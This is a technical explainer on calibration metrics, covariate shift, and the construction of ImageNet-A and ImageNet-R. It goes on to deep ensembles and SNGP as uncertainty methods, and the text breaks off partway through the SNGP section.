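# Uncertainty estimation under covariate shift: deep ensembles, SNGP, AugMix and Mixup on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

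## Confidence, calibration and covariate shift

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list for every picture. Uncertainty estimation is the task of attaching to each label a number that indicates how far a user should trust it, and almost all modern classifiers produce such a number as a by-product. This number matters most when the label is wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may leave an error unquestioned if the model reports 95% certainty, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the error.

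Researchers have proposed many ways to make a network's confidence more reliable. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, uses a single network but bounds its weight matrices and replaces its output layer. AugMix and Mixup alter the training images. AugMix mixes randomly altered copies of one picture, while Mixup averages two pictures and also averages their labels. RegMixup, a variant of Mixup, trains on both strongly mixed and unmixed pictures. The hard test for all these methods is a picture unlike those used in training. Two common sources are ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network gets wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions.

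### From logits to confidence

Both test sets take their classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million training images. Experiments on ImageNet usually use ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 that labelled 76.60% of ImageNet's ordinary test images correctly.

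For an image $x$ the network computes one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and fox, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "cat" with confidence 0.844.

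This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that such answers are right 84.4% of the time. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) attributed part of this to training, because a network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) followed a ResNet-50 through training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. After the 150th pass through the data, the loss on test images began to rise. Misclassified images accounted for all of the rise, because the network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions.

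### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its share of right answers. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the correct one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this condition directly on a finite test set, because hardly any two images receive exactly the same confidence. The standard remedy is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over $M$ bins, weighted by bin size:

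$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them classified correctly and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Take 100 images and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
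|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15, which many papers would report as 15%. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. The formula takes absolute values, so these errors do not cancel, and the ECE is larger than the 0.11 difference between average confidence (0.66) and accuracy (0.55) over all 100 images.

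Half the images in the example sit in the top bin, and real networks crowd their predictions there even more. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore also report AdaECE, for adaptive ECE. The formula is the same, but the bin edges move so that every bin holds the same number of predictions:

$$\text{AdaECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \quad \text{with } |B_1| = \dots = |B_M|$$

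According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), estimates from equal-count bins have lower bias than estimates from equal-width bins. The choice can change the result considerably. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), one set of GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. The effect may be smaller for an image classifier, because language models asked to state a confidence favour a few round numbers. An ECE from one paper and an AdaECE from another are not directly comparable, and neither are two ECEs that use different numbers of bins.

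### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

A low ECE does not show that a classifier's probabilities are informative. A classifier could ignore the image, assign probability 0.001 to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and always predict the first one. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, its ECE would be zero because its accuracy and confidence would both be 0.001.

Statisticians have a name for measures that avoid this trap. A scoring rule assigns a loss $\ell(q, y)$ to a predicted distribution $q$ when the correct class turns out to be $y$. It is proper if, whatever the true distribution $p$, no prediction achieves a lower expected loss than $p$ itself:

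$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\ell(p, y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\ell(q, y)] \quad \text{for every } q$$

It is strictly proper if only $q = p$ reaches the minimum. The two best-known strictly proper rules are the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is also the usual training loss, and the Brier score:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

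In these formulas $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for image $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the picture with logits 4, 2 and 1 shows a cat, its NLL is 0.17 and its Brier score is 0.04. If it shows a dog, they are 2.17 and 1.50. The Brier score of a single image cannot exceed 2, but the NLL grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so a few confident errors can dominate an average NLL.

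Suppose an imaginary classifier has the same 76.6% accuracy as the ResNet-50 above, always has confidence 0.766 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. Its ECE is zero, the same as that of the program that ignores its input, but its NLL is 2.16 rather than 6.91 and its Brier score is 0.41 rather than 1.00. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), who describe SNGP in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, reject ECE as a training objective because predictions other than the true probabilities can also minimize it.

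On a finite test set, forecasting the true probabilities may not minimise ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a yes-or-no example in which the true chance of "yes" varies from item to item between 1/3 and 2/3. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while forecasting the exact chance for each item gives an ECE of at least 1/3. This is because every exact forecast is different, so each item forms its own group, in which "yes" happens either always or never. Binning makes this case less extreme, but the paper also proves that replacing all forecasts with their average never raises the error under any calibration measure known before its own.

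ECE without bins is also unstable. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) describes an example with two equally common inputs, one always negative and one always positive. Predicting 1/2 for both gives an ECE of 0. Predicting just below 1/2 for the negative input and just above 1/2 for the positive one raises the ECE to almost 1/2, even though the predictions now correctly differ between the two inputs.

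ECE is still useful because NLL and the Brier score have the opposite weakness. Any proper score combines a calibration term with a term for how well the predictions separate the classes. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) therefore treats the Brier score as a measure of overall performance that mixes model fit with calibration. A method that only raises accuracy can improve both scores without improving its calibration, so it is sensible to read ECE alongside accuracy and at least one proper score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, goes further and treats equal-count ECE as a secondary diagnostic, so that an uninformative constant prediction cannot look strong. Researchers use AUROC, a ranking measure, for the separate question of whether low confidence identifies individual errors.

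### Covariate shift

All these measures depend on the test images. Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the distributions of images in training and testing, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. Covariate shift means that

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \ne p_{\text{test}}(x) \quad \text{while} \quad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

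Under covariate shift, the distribution of pictures changes but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where a cartoon cat still counts as a cat. Out-of-distribution detection is a different problem, in which the picture belongs to none of the training classes, so no label the classifier can give is correct.

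Covariate shift can harm calibration even though the relation between images and labels stays fixed. A classifier that had learned $p(y \mid x)$ exactly would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, but real classifiers are at best calibrated on average, and that average depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network has confidence 0.8 on two equally common kinds of photograph, and is right on 95% of one kind and 65% of the other. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If the harder kind comes to make up 90% of the images, accuracy at confidence 0.8 drops to 68%, although the network's output for each image is unchanged.

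That example only reshuffles familiar images. Formal treatments such as *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) also require that the training distribution cover every input that can occur in testing. One can then correct for the shift by giving more weight to training images of the kinds that are common in the test set. If the training set has no cartoons, there are none to reweight, and confidence on cartoons depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Much of the literature on natural image shifts uses the term "covariate shift" without requiring this coverage.

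### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated network leaves the network alone. Temperature scaling divides all its logits by one positive constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities move from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The answer is still "cat" because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it.

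Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out labelled images. In the example, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ raises the NLL by 0.29 if the picture shows a cat and lowers it by 0.71 if it shows a dog, so raising $T$ reduces the average NLL when the network makes enough confident mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best temperature is the one at which the network's actual NLL equals the NLL expected under its own probabilities. Pinto and colleagues instead minimised ECE on a tenth of ImageNet's test images, which they excluded from the evaluation, and got $T = 1.19$ for a standard ResNet-50. That would lower the network's confidence in "cat" from 0.844 to 0.79.

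Temperature scaling works well on ordinary test images, even though it fits only a single number. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. They state their assumption that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution.

Covariate shift breaks that assumption. Suppose every image had the logits of the cat picture, and the network was right on 84.4% of them before the shift. Then $T = 1$ is correct. If the shift cuts accuracy to 50%, confidence should fall to 0.5, which takes a temperature of about 3.6. That temperature can't be estimated from the unshifted images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a large-scale benchmark from Google, documented this failure. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), scaling with a temperature fitted on clear satellite images slightly raised the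 average ECE under heavy cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403 for one group of models and from 0.241 to 0.251 for another.

Temperature scaling is useful for comparing methods even where it fails to calibrate them. Two networks can differ in ECE only because one has lower confidence on every image, and dividing the logits by a constant removes that difference. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) scales its models to remove this confounder, which can hide other trends in calibration. If a method has lower ECE than a standard network only before both are scaled, it adds little to what temperature scaling alone would achieve.

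## How ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R were built

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of ImageNet's classes. Both contain pictures as people posted them online, whereas ImageNet-C contains images that a program has altered with noise or blur. The two sets differ mainly in how their images were selected. Researchers kept a photograph for ImageNet-A only if a ResNet-50 misclassified it, while people chose the images for ImageNet-R by looking at them.

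### The ResNet-50 filter behind ImageNet-A

ImageNet's test images tend to be clear close-ups, and a network can often classify them correctly from a background cue, such as the green pasture behind a cow. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) set out to build a test set, ImageNet-A, without such easy images. The title refers to unmodified photographs that mislead classifiers. The paper also introduces ImageNet-O, a companion set for out-of-distribution detection.

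For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks et al. first picked 200 ImageNet classes that would be egregious to confuse with one another. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), things that have changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), common backdrops ("valley") and classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house". They then downloaded candidate photographs from sites including Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, where users post and label pictures of animals.

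Two ResNet-50s classified every candidate. Both had trained on all of ImageNet. One then had further training on the 200 classes alone, and for the other the researchers used only the 200 relevant logits out of 1,000. Each network saw ten crops of the photograph, which in the usual procedure means five positions and their mirror images. The researchers deleted the photograph if either of these conditions held:

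- the networks classified any crop correctly;
- either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

The 15% threshold applies only to the correct class, so a photograph can stay in the set however confident the network is in its wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, describe the rule as deleting images that the network misclassified with low confidence, but that is not what the original paper says.

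Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then selected clear photographs that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the limit of 15 per confusion, and the students chose 80. The finished set has 7,500 images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could classify about 90% of them correctly.

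Networks that played no part in the filtering also do badly on these photographs. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, gets about 2% right, roughly 90 percentage points less than on ordinary photographs. The network used for the filtering does worst, however. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that a ResNet-50 got 0.21% of ImageNet-A right, while AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, got 1.75%. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50, it got 2.17%. Accuracy near zero is therefore partly a result of selecting photographs that particular trained networks got wrong, and it leaves the measured calibration error close to the average confidence.

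### Paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), a set of 30,000 images, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected paintings, drawings and other renditions, which ImageNet's collectors had been told to leave out in favour of photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier recognises an object by its shape when the texture is unfamiliar, as people do with line drawings.

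ImageNet-R has its own list of 200 classes. As with ImageNet-A, the researchers chose classes so that mistakes would be egregious and labels reliable, since few people could tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. They also needed classes that artists and toy makers depict, and strawberries were easier to find than radiators. Most images come from Flickr searches that combine a class with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The styles include paintings, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, plush objects, toys and video games. The dataset also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, with mirrored duplicates and all-black images removed.

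Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk selected the ImageNet-R images that showed the intended class. Graduate students then checked that each label was correct and that no image needed more than one. *The Many Faces of Robustness* describes no step in which a classifier removes images, and its appendix distinguishes ImageNet-A as "adversarially filtered". ImageNet-R therefore contains easy images as well as hard ones. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes and 63.9% of ImageNet-R images. It still classifies more than a third of ImageNet-R correctly, which is enough to compare its confidence on right and wrong answers.

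### Small objects and confusing backgrounds in ImageNet-A

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues listed typical errors. Networks associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Their predictions for pictures of one swimming alligator varied among "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Li and colleagues compared stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet and ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A photographs had more clutter and smaller animals, and some of the stingrays lay on the shore or hung in the air instead of swimming. The network classified one stingray picture as "volcano" with confidence 0.878 and gave "stingray" 0.03. They also mapped the regions that contributed most to the network's prediction in 100 random images. In about 70% of the misclassified images, those regions did not overlap with the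 object.

If the background causes the errors, locating the object first should help. Li and colleagues tested this with object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label each one. A detector built on a ResNeXt-101 network classified 22.31% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 7.43% for the same network used as an ordinary classifier at the same resolution. The comparison somewhat favours the detector, which was trained on hand-drawn boxes for these 200 classes. Background is only part of the difficulty, since networks still did much worse than trained human annotators when the team cropped the objects by hand.

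The framing of an image also affects accuracy. Taesiri and colleagues made 324 versions of each image, using 36 levels of zoom at nine positions, and counted a network as successful if it got any version right. Random guessing could score up to 100% on this test with 200 classes, so their results for a chosen set of 36 versions, where guessing would reach only 18%, are more informative. With these versions, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 55.68% on ImageNet-A and 61.42% on ImageNet-R. Enlarging the image and taking the centre, with no choice among versions, raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

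ImageNet-A has a strong centre bias. With the best zoom chosen for each position, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher at the centre than at the worst other position, while in ImageNet-R the gap was at most about five points. A model may therefore improve on ImageNet-A by focusing on the middle of the picture rather than by recognising unusual objects better. ImageNet-R and a related set of sketches gained most from zooming out, and averaging over enlarged crops lowered accuracy on both.

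The filter may have produced part of this pattern. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied a version of it to 10,000 ordinary ImageNet test images from the same 200 classes. Among the correctly labelled images that passed, the object typically filled 21% of the picture, compared with 44% in the whole pool. Ten crops test a network at different positions but not different scales, which would explain why images with small central objects pass the filter and why zooming in lets networks classify so many of them correctly.

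### Scoring on 200 classes instead of 1,000

A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 logits, but 800 of them belong to classes that never occur in ImageNet-A, and likewise for ImageNet-R. 200-class scoring discards those logits and applies the softmax to the rest. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that the same step works for models that match pictures with text, without training a new classifier. If $S$ is the set of retained classes and $p_k$ the original probability of class $k$, the new probability is

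$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } k \in S.$$

A hypothetical network has five classes (cat, dog, fox, sofa and lamp), and its test set contains only the three animal classes. A picture of a cat on a sofa gets the logits 3, 1, 0, 4 and 0, in that order, and a picture of a fox gets 0, 3, 2, 2 and 2.

| Picture | Scored on five classes | Scored on three classes |
|---|---|---|
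| Cat on a sofa | "sofa", confidence 0.69, wrong | "cat", confidence 0.84, right |
| Fox | "dog", confidence 0.46, wrong | "dog", confidence 0.71, wrong |
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accuracy can never fall under the smaller list, because a correct class that had the largest logit still has the largest among the classes that remain. The correct class can only gain probability, so the NLL cannot rise either. Confidence rises whenever the original answer is one of the retained classes, as with the fox, but it may fall if the network had assigned most of its probability to a discarded class. Calibration error can therefore rise or fall, and results from the two kinds of scoring aren't comparable.

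Guo reapplied the ImageNet-A filter to real images. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% of the images were misclassified by a ResNet-50 on all ten crops and met the 15% condition, compared with 2.3% when only 200 classes were allowed. The additional failures with 1,000 classes occurred because the model confused the image with a class outside the 200, or because the other 800 classes left too little probability for the correct one.

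### Wrong labels

A filter that keeps only the photographs a network gets wrong also tends to keep mislabelled ones, because a network that correctly names the object in a mislabelled photograph is counted as wrong. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet's ordinary test images, using new labels that another group had produced. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label.

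ImageNet-A seems largely unaffected by this. Guo had one annotator judge 200 of its images without seeing any model outputs. The annotator reached a decision on 140, and 10% of those had a wrong label (95% interval 5–16%). The share for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes is 6.5%, which is inside that interval. In the replay of the filter, 24.1% of the surviving images had wrong labels, so the students' final selection probably removed many mislabeled images, although the replay started from different photographs. The 10% estimate is rough, because the share could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on how the 60 undecided images are counted.

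The new ImageNet labels come from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, who also estimated errors in both test sets without human annotators. They took the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agreed. In ImageNet-A there were 3,541 such images, and the shared answer contradicted the official label in 14.80% of them. On relabelled ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the shared answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. They attributed the difference to bad labels:

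$$(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A. The same calculation gives 456 images in ImageNet-R, or 1.5%. Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds, assuming that the two models err together no more often on the new sets than on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because the filter selected images that networks misclassify. Guo's results also give reason for caution about using models as judges here, since two recent vision-language models together caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found.

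### Accuracy of leading pretrained models

Both sets have become much easier for models that learn from billions of web images. Such a model can classify a picture "zero-shot", without ImageNet training, by comparing it with a text for each class name. Researchers can also freeze the model and train one linear layer on ImageNet photographs, which is called a linear probe. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports zero-shot results for its own largest model, PEcore G, and for Google's SigLIP 2. *DINOv3* (2025) compares linear probes, including one on a model that learned from images without labels or captions.

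| Model | Method | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | trained on ImageNet | 0.21 | 35.39 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | zero-shot | 71.28 | 87.74 | Taesiri and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 86.9 | 91.1 | *DINOv3* |
| PEcore G | linear probe | 89.0 | 92.2 | *DINOv3* |
| SigLIP 2 (g-opt) | zero-shot | 90.5 | 96.6 | *Perception Encoder* |
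| PEcore G | zero-shot | 92.6 | 96.5 | *Perception Encoder* |

In November 2026, Guo tested 103 public classifiers on 600 randomly chosen ImageNet-A images. The best scored 91.5%, about the same as the leading results of 2025, and the ResNet-50 came last.

At scores this high, label errors begin to matter. If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong and a model never reproduced a wrong label, it could not score above 90%. Either the true share is lower or models sometimes match a wrong label, and scoring on only 200 classes makes such matches more likely. Guo's two model judges both flagged 24 of the 600 images as mislabeled, and for 17 of these the class they proposed was outside the 200. A classifier scored on 200 classes can't output that class and may output the official label instead.

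It is also unclear how far ImageNet-R still counts as a shift for models trained on web images. Hendrycks and colleagues found early evidence of this problem when they trained a large network on about a billion pictures from Instagram, which is full of drawings and other artwork. Its error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2%. By contrast, training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet ten times larger lowered its ImageNet-R error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Li and colleagues raise a similar worry about ImageNet-A, whose photographs may come from the same online sources as the web data. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet avoids most of this uncertainty because renditions were deliberately left out of ImageNet.

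## How deep ensembles and SNGP change a network's confidence

A deep ensemble lowers confidence on images where its networks disagree about the label, and SNGP lowers it on images that lie far from the training images. Neither method needs shifted images in training.

### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights. Their procedure has four steps:

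1. Choose the number of networks $M$. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule such as NLL as the loss.
4. For a new image, average the probabilities that the networks give to each class.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse, and that random initialization and shuffling made the members different enough without it.

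Random starts matter because a network's training loss has many separate minima, and the starting weights and the order of the images determine which one the network reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence from Fort and colleagues that networks with different starts settle in distinct minima separated by regions of high loss. But networks with different weights can still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, note that many minima give essentially the same predictions because of such symmetries. An ensemble is useful when its members also extrapolate differently. Training pushes them all towards the same answers on the training photographs, but they can still differ on a painting.

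The main drawback of deep ensembles is that five networks need five times the computation, memory and storage of one. In the first paper on SNGP, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), Liu, Lin and colleagues timed predictions on CIFAR-10. A standard network took 3.91 milliseconds per image, SNGP 6.25 and an ensemble of ten networks 38.10. Ensembles that use less computation tend to have less varied networks. Snapshot ensembles, for example, save copies of one network at several points in a single training run, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg these copies typically stay near the same minimum.

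### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.3, 0.7). The average is (0.6, 0.4), so the ensemble predicts the first class with confidence 0.6. The networks' own confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed this average. If $k^*$ is the class that the ensemble predicts and $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$, then

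$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}_{k^*} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

because no network gives $k^*$ more than its own highest probability. The two sides are equal when every network ranks $k^*$ first. If the second network had answered (0.7, 0.3), the ensemble's confidence would have been 0.8, exactly the average. An ensemble is therefore less confident than its average member only on images where the members disagree about the top label.

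An ensemble can also average the logits and then apply the softmax, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the first pair of networks, the geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.520$ and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.7} = 0.265$, which give a confidence of 0.66 instead of 0.6.

An ensemble that averages logits can be more confident than any of its members. For example, if two networks give three classes the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49), averaging the probabilities gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). Averaging the logits gives the first class 0.78, because a near-zero probability from one network almost eliminates a class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average probabilities, and "deep ensemble" normally means that version.

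Whether an ensemble averages its members' probabilities or their logits, its NLL on any image is at most the average NLL of its members, because NLL is a convex function of both. This holds for every test set, however far it has shifted. There is no such guarantee for ECE.

### Why calibrated networks make an underconfident ensemble

If every member of an ensemble is perfectly calibrated, each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the ensemble's average confidence is at most the average accuracy of its members. When the ensemble is more accurate than its members, as it usually is, it must therefore be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. In the 2022 SNGP paper, Liu and colleagues report that ensembling raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.2% to 77.9%. If the single networks had been perfectly calibrated, the ensemble's average confidence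 would have been at least 1.7 percentage points below its accuracy.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on the same group of images with similar confidence, the ensemble cannot be more accurate on that group than its average member. This limit comes from using the highest class probability as the confidence. A weaker kind of calibration, which only requires the average probability of each class to match how often that class occurs, still holds after averaging because it doesn't involve a maximum.

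Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging always lowered confidence in ensembles of 30 networks trained on small sets of images. This improved calibration when the single networks were overconfident, and typically worsened it when they were already calibrated or underconfident. They recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities, because calibrating each network before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident. In their experiments with little training data, this method could halve the ECE compared with an unscaled ensemble.

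Under covariate shift, an ensemble's members are usually overconfident, so lowering confidence helps, but the reduction may be too small. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by their distance from the training set, using features from a separate network trained without labels. As the distance grew, the ensembles' confidence fell, but their accuracy fell faster, so they became more overconfident.

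### Errors that all members share

Averaging cannot correct a mistake that every member makes. If five networks classify a stingray on a beach as "volcano" with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82, the ensemble also predicts "volcano", with confidence 0.88. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an ensemble of ten networks trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. The ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. It confidently classified points far from all the training data because its members extrapolated in the same way.

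Even a newly trained ResNet-50 classifies only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, so nearly all members of a ResNet-50 ensemble will be wrong on a typical image. The ensemble becomes less confident than its average member only if the members predict different wrong labels, and the way the dataset was built doesn't determine how often that happens.

### The argument for uniform predictions far from the data

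SNGP starts from the question of what a classifier should predict where it has no information. Imagine an opponent who sees the predicted probabilities for $K$ classes and then chooses the correct label. Any prediction other than the uniform one gives some class a probability below $1/K$. The opponent can choose that class, and the NLL will exceed $\log K$. The uniform prediction has an NLL of exactly $\log K$ whatever the opponent does, so it has the smallest worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of scoring rules that includes NLL and the Brier score. The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

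$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{known}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{known}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{unknown})$$

Here $P(\text{known})$ is the probability that the image belongs to the region the training data cover, and $p_{\text{known}}$ is what the network has learned there. To estimate $P(\text{known})$, the network needs some measure of how far an image is from the training images, a property Liu and colleagues call distance awareness.

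The argument assumes, as stated in a footnote, that outside the known region the correct label is always as far from the prediction as possible and all classes are semantically distinct. The paper acknowledges that a non-uniform prediction still makes sense when an unfamiliar image is related to a known class, as a pickup truck is to a truck.

The first assumption fails on ImageNet-R. Its paintings and toys are unusual, but each has a correct class, and a standard ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of them correctly. A uniform prediction over the 200 classes has an NLL of $\log 200 = 5.30$. A classifier that gives probability 0.361 to the ResNet-50's answer and divides the rest equally among the other 199 classes has an NLL of 4.04, so a uniform prediction would discard useful information.

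ImageNet-A is much closer to the worst case in the argument because its makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. For a network with 2.17% accuracy, the same calculation gives a loss of 5.28, barely better than uniform. Uniform predictions are therefore nearly optimal for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but on ImageNet-R they discard useful information from the network.

### From distance to confidence in SNGP

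In a standard network, the last hidden layer turns an image into a list of features $h$, and each logit is a weighted sum of those features. Confidence depends on how far $h$ lies from the boundaries between classes. An image can be unlike anything in the training set and still have features far from every boundary, in which case the network is highly confident.

SNGP replaces this output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are related. SNGP uses the kernel

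$$k(h, h') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - h'\rVert^2\right)$$

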